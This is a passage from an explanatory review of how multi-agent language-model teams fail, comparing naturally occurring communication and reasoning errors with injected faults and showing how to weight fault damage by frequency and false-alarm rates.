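Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied errors that arose on their own. They ran 7,300 tasks, mostly as debates between three, five or seven agents, on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. The teams failed 3,543 of the tasks. The researchers analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round and, for comparison, 500 successes.

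The successful runs contained 2.4 errors on average, and 91.2% contained at least one. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successes and 18.4% of comparable failures. The researchers labelled the two groups differently, so this gap doesn't show that communication errors are harmless or helpful.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the labelling model knew | The run had failed | Neither the outcome nor the right answer |
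| What it had to do | Explain the failure and suggest three to eight tags | List any errors it could support with a quotation, or none |

A model asked to explain a failure will pick out what seems to have caused it, while one asked to list errors will also include small ones, such as weak reasoning that went unchallenged. Pitre and colleagues give this explanation and say they interpret only large gaps.

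Some of the large gaps are doubtful too. Premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking the answer, appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. In another part of the study, a model that didn't know the outcomes labelled 304 debates, one correct and one incorrect for each of 152 questions. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. This part also matched the questions and used a tighter definition, which may explain some of the change, but much of the original gap probably came from the labelling.

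Pitre and colleagues found failures to recover in 94% of failed runs and 37% of successful ones, but part of this gap results from how they define these failures. Their definition includes not reaching the better-supported answer after a disagreement, and a team that ends with the right answer is very unlikely to have failed in this way.

The figure of 2.4 errors also depends on the prompt, and judge models can mistake the mention of an error for an actual error. The safer conclusion is that successful teams often make errors. A "clean" run, meaning one with no injected fault, may therefore still contain errors, and an injected fault adds to whatever errors the agents already make.

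### Where injected and natural errors differ

Pitre and colleagues use "communication errors" to mean that agents ignored evidence, misunderstood each other or contributed little. Their taxonomy has no category for messages that were lost, delayed or altered in transit. The closest category is poor information sharing, in which an agent keeps relevant information to itself, and it appeared in only 29 of the 3,211 failures. The study therefore can't show how common or harmful message faults are.

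The most frequent specific errors were keeping a wrong interpretation after being corrected (62.1% of failures) and premature consensus (59.6%). Both involve the group as well as the individual agent. Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

Most injection experiments instead put an error into only one agent. If the worker has a false seat count, the verifier may still have the right one. But agents that run on the same model may misread a question in the same way, and then none of them has the right answer. When Yu and colleagues put errors into an input that all agents shared, accuracy fell far more than when they corrupted one agent's input. A test with a single faulty agent may therefore underestimate the harm of natural errors that several agents share.

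Some injected faults resemble ones that occur without injection. AgentChaos injects empty replies, for example, and agents in Pitre and colleagues' debates sometimes gave blank answers on their own. On average, 46.3% of the debates contained at least one answer counted as "unknown", and 36.9% of those answers were blank. Agents that gave an unknown answer gave a definite one in the next round about half the time, though the rate ranged from 10.7% on medical questions to 75.0% on financial ones. The agents included a model with only 3 billion weights, so blank answers may be rarer in teams of stronger models.

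### Weighting damage by frequency

Even a perfectly realistic fault can matter little if it is rare, so its damage has to be weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose an agent fault occurs in 5% of runs and lowers the success rate in those runs by 20 points. A message fault occurs in 0.5% of runs and lowers it by 80 points. Averaged over all runs, the losses are:

agent fault: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 point

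message fault: 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 points

In an injection experiment, the message fault would appear four times as harmful as the agent fault, but the agent fault loses the team more points overall. Their average losses would be equal if the message fault occurred in 1.25% of runs (1.0 / 80). If an operator knows only that the message fault's frequency is between 0.1% and 2%, its average loss could be from 0.08 to 1.6 points. More injection experiments would not show which fault to fix first.

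The frequency has to be per run, and a small risk per message adds up. If each of 20 messages has an independent 0.1% chance of being corrupted:

chance of at least one fault = 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

At 80 points per affected run, that would cost 1.6 points on average, more than the agent fault.

How often faults occur also affects how useful a diagnosis method is. In AgentChaosBench, 250 of the 275 runs have a fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly identified 22 of the 25 clean runs and raised false alarms on the other three (12%). If only 10 of 1,000 runs in real use had a fault, the 990 clean runs would produce about 119 false alarms at the same rate, and at most 10 alarms would be correct.

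The published figures cover only part of what an operator would need.

| Fault or error | What researchers measured | What an operator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in reasoning and discussion | How often they occur in test debates (Pitre and colleagues) | How often they occur in ordinary work |
| Blank or unknown answers | How often they occur in test debates (Pitre and colleagues) | The rate for the model in use |
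| Tool faults | Which kinds developers report (Iannillo and colleagues) | The share of calls that fail |
| Lost, late or altered messages | The damage at a rate the testers set (Zhou and colleagues) | The share of messages affected |

Only the first two rows include natural frequencies, which come from test questions rather than real use. Problem reports can show which tool faults developers notice, but not how many calls succeeded. The tester chooses how often message faults occur in an experiment. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of these faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them in a live system. The damage they cause may therefore need a small weight.

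Operators could fill some of these gaps from their own logs, which usually record timeouts, error codes and retries. But a report that loses its seat count between agents triggers none of these. To count such faults, an operator would have to compare what each agent sent with what its teammates received, at least for a sample of messages. Otherwise, the count will mostly include faults that the system already detects.
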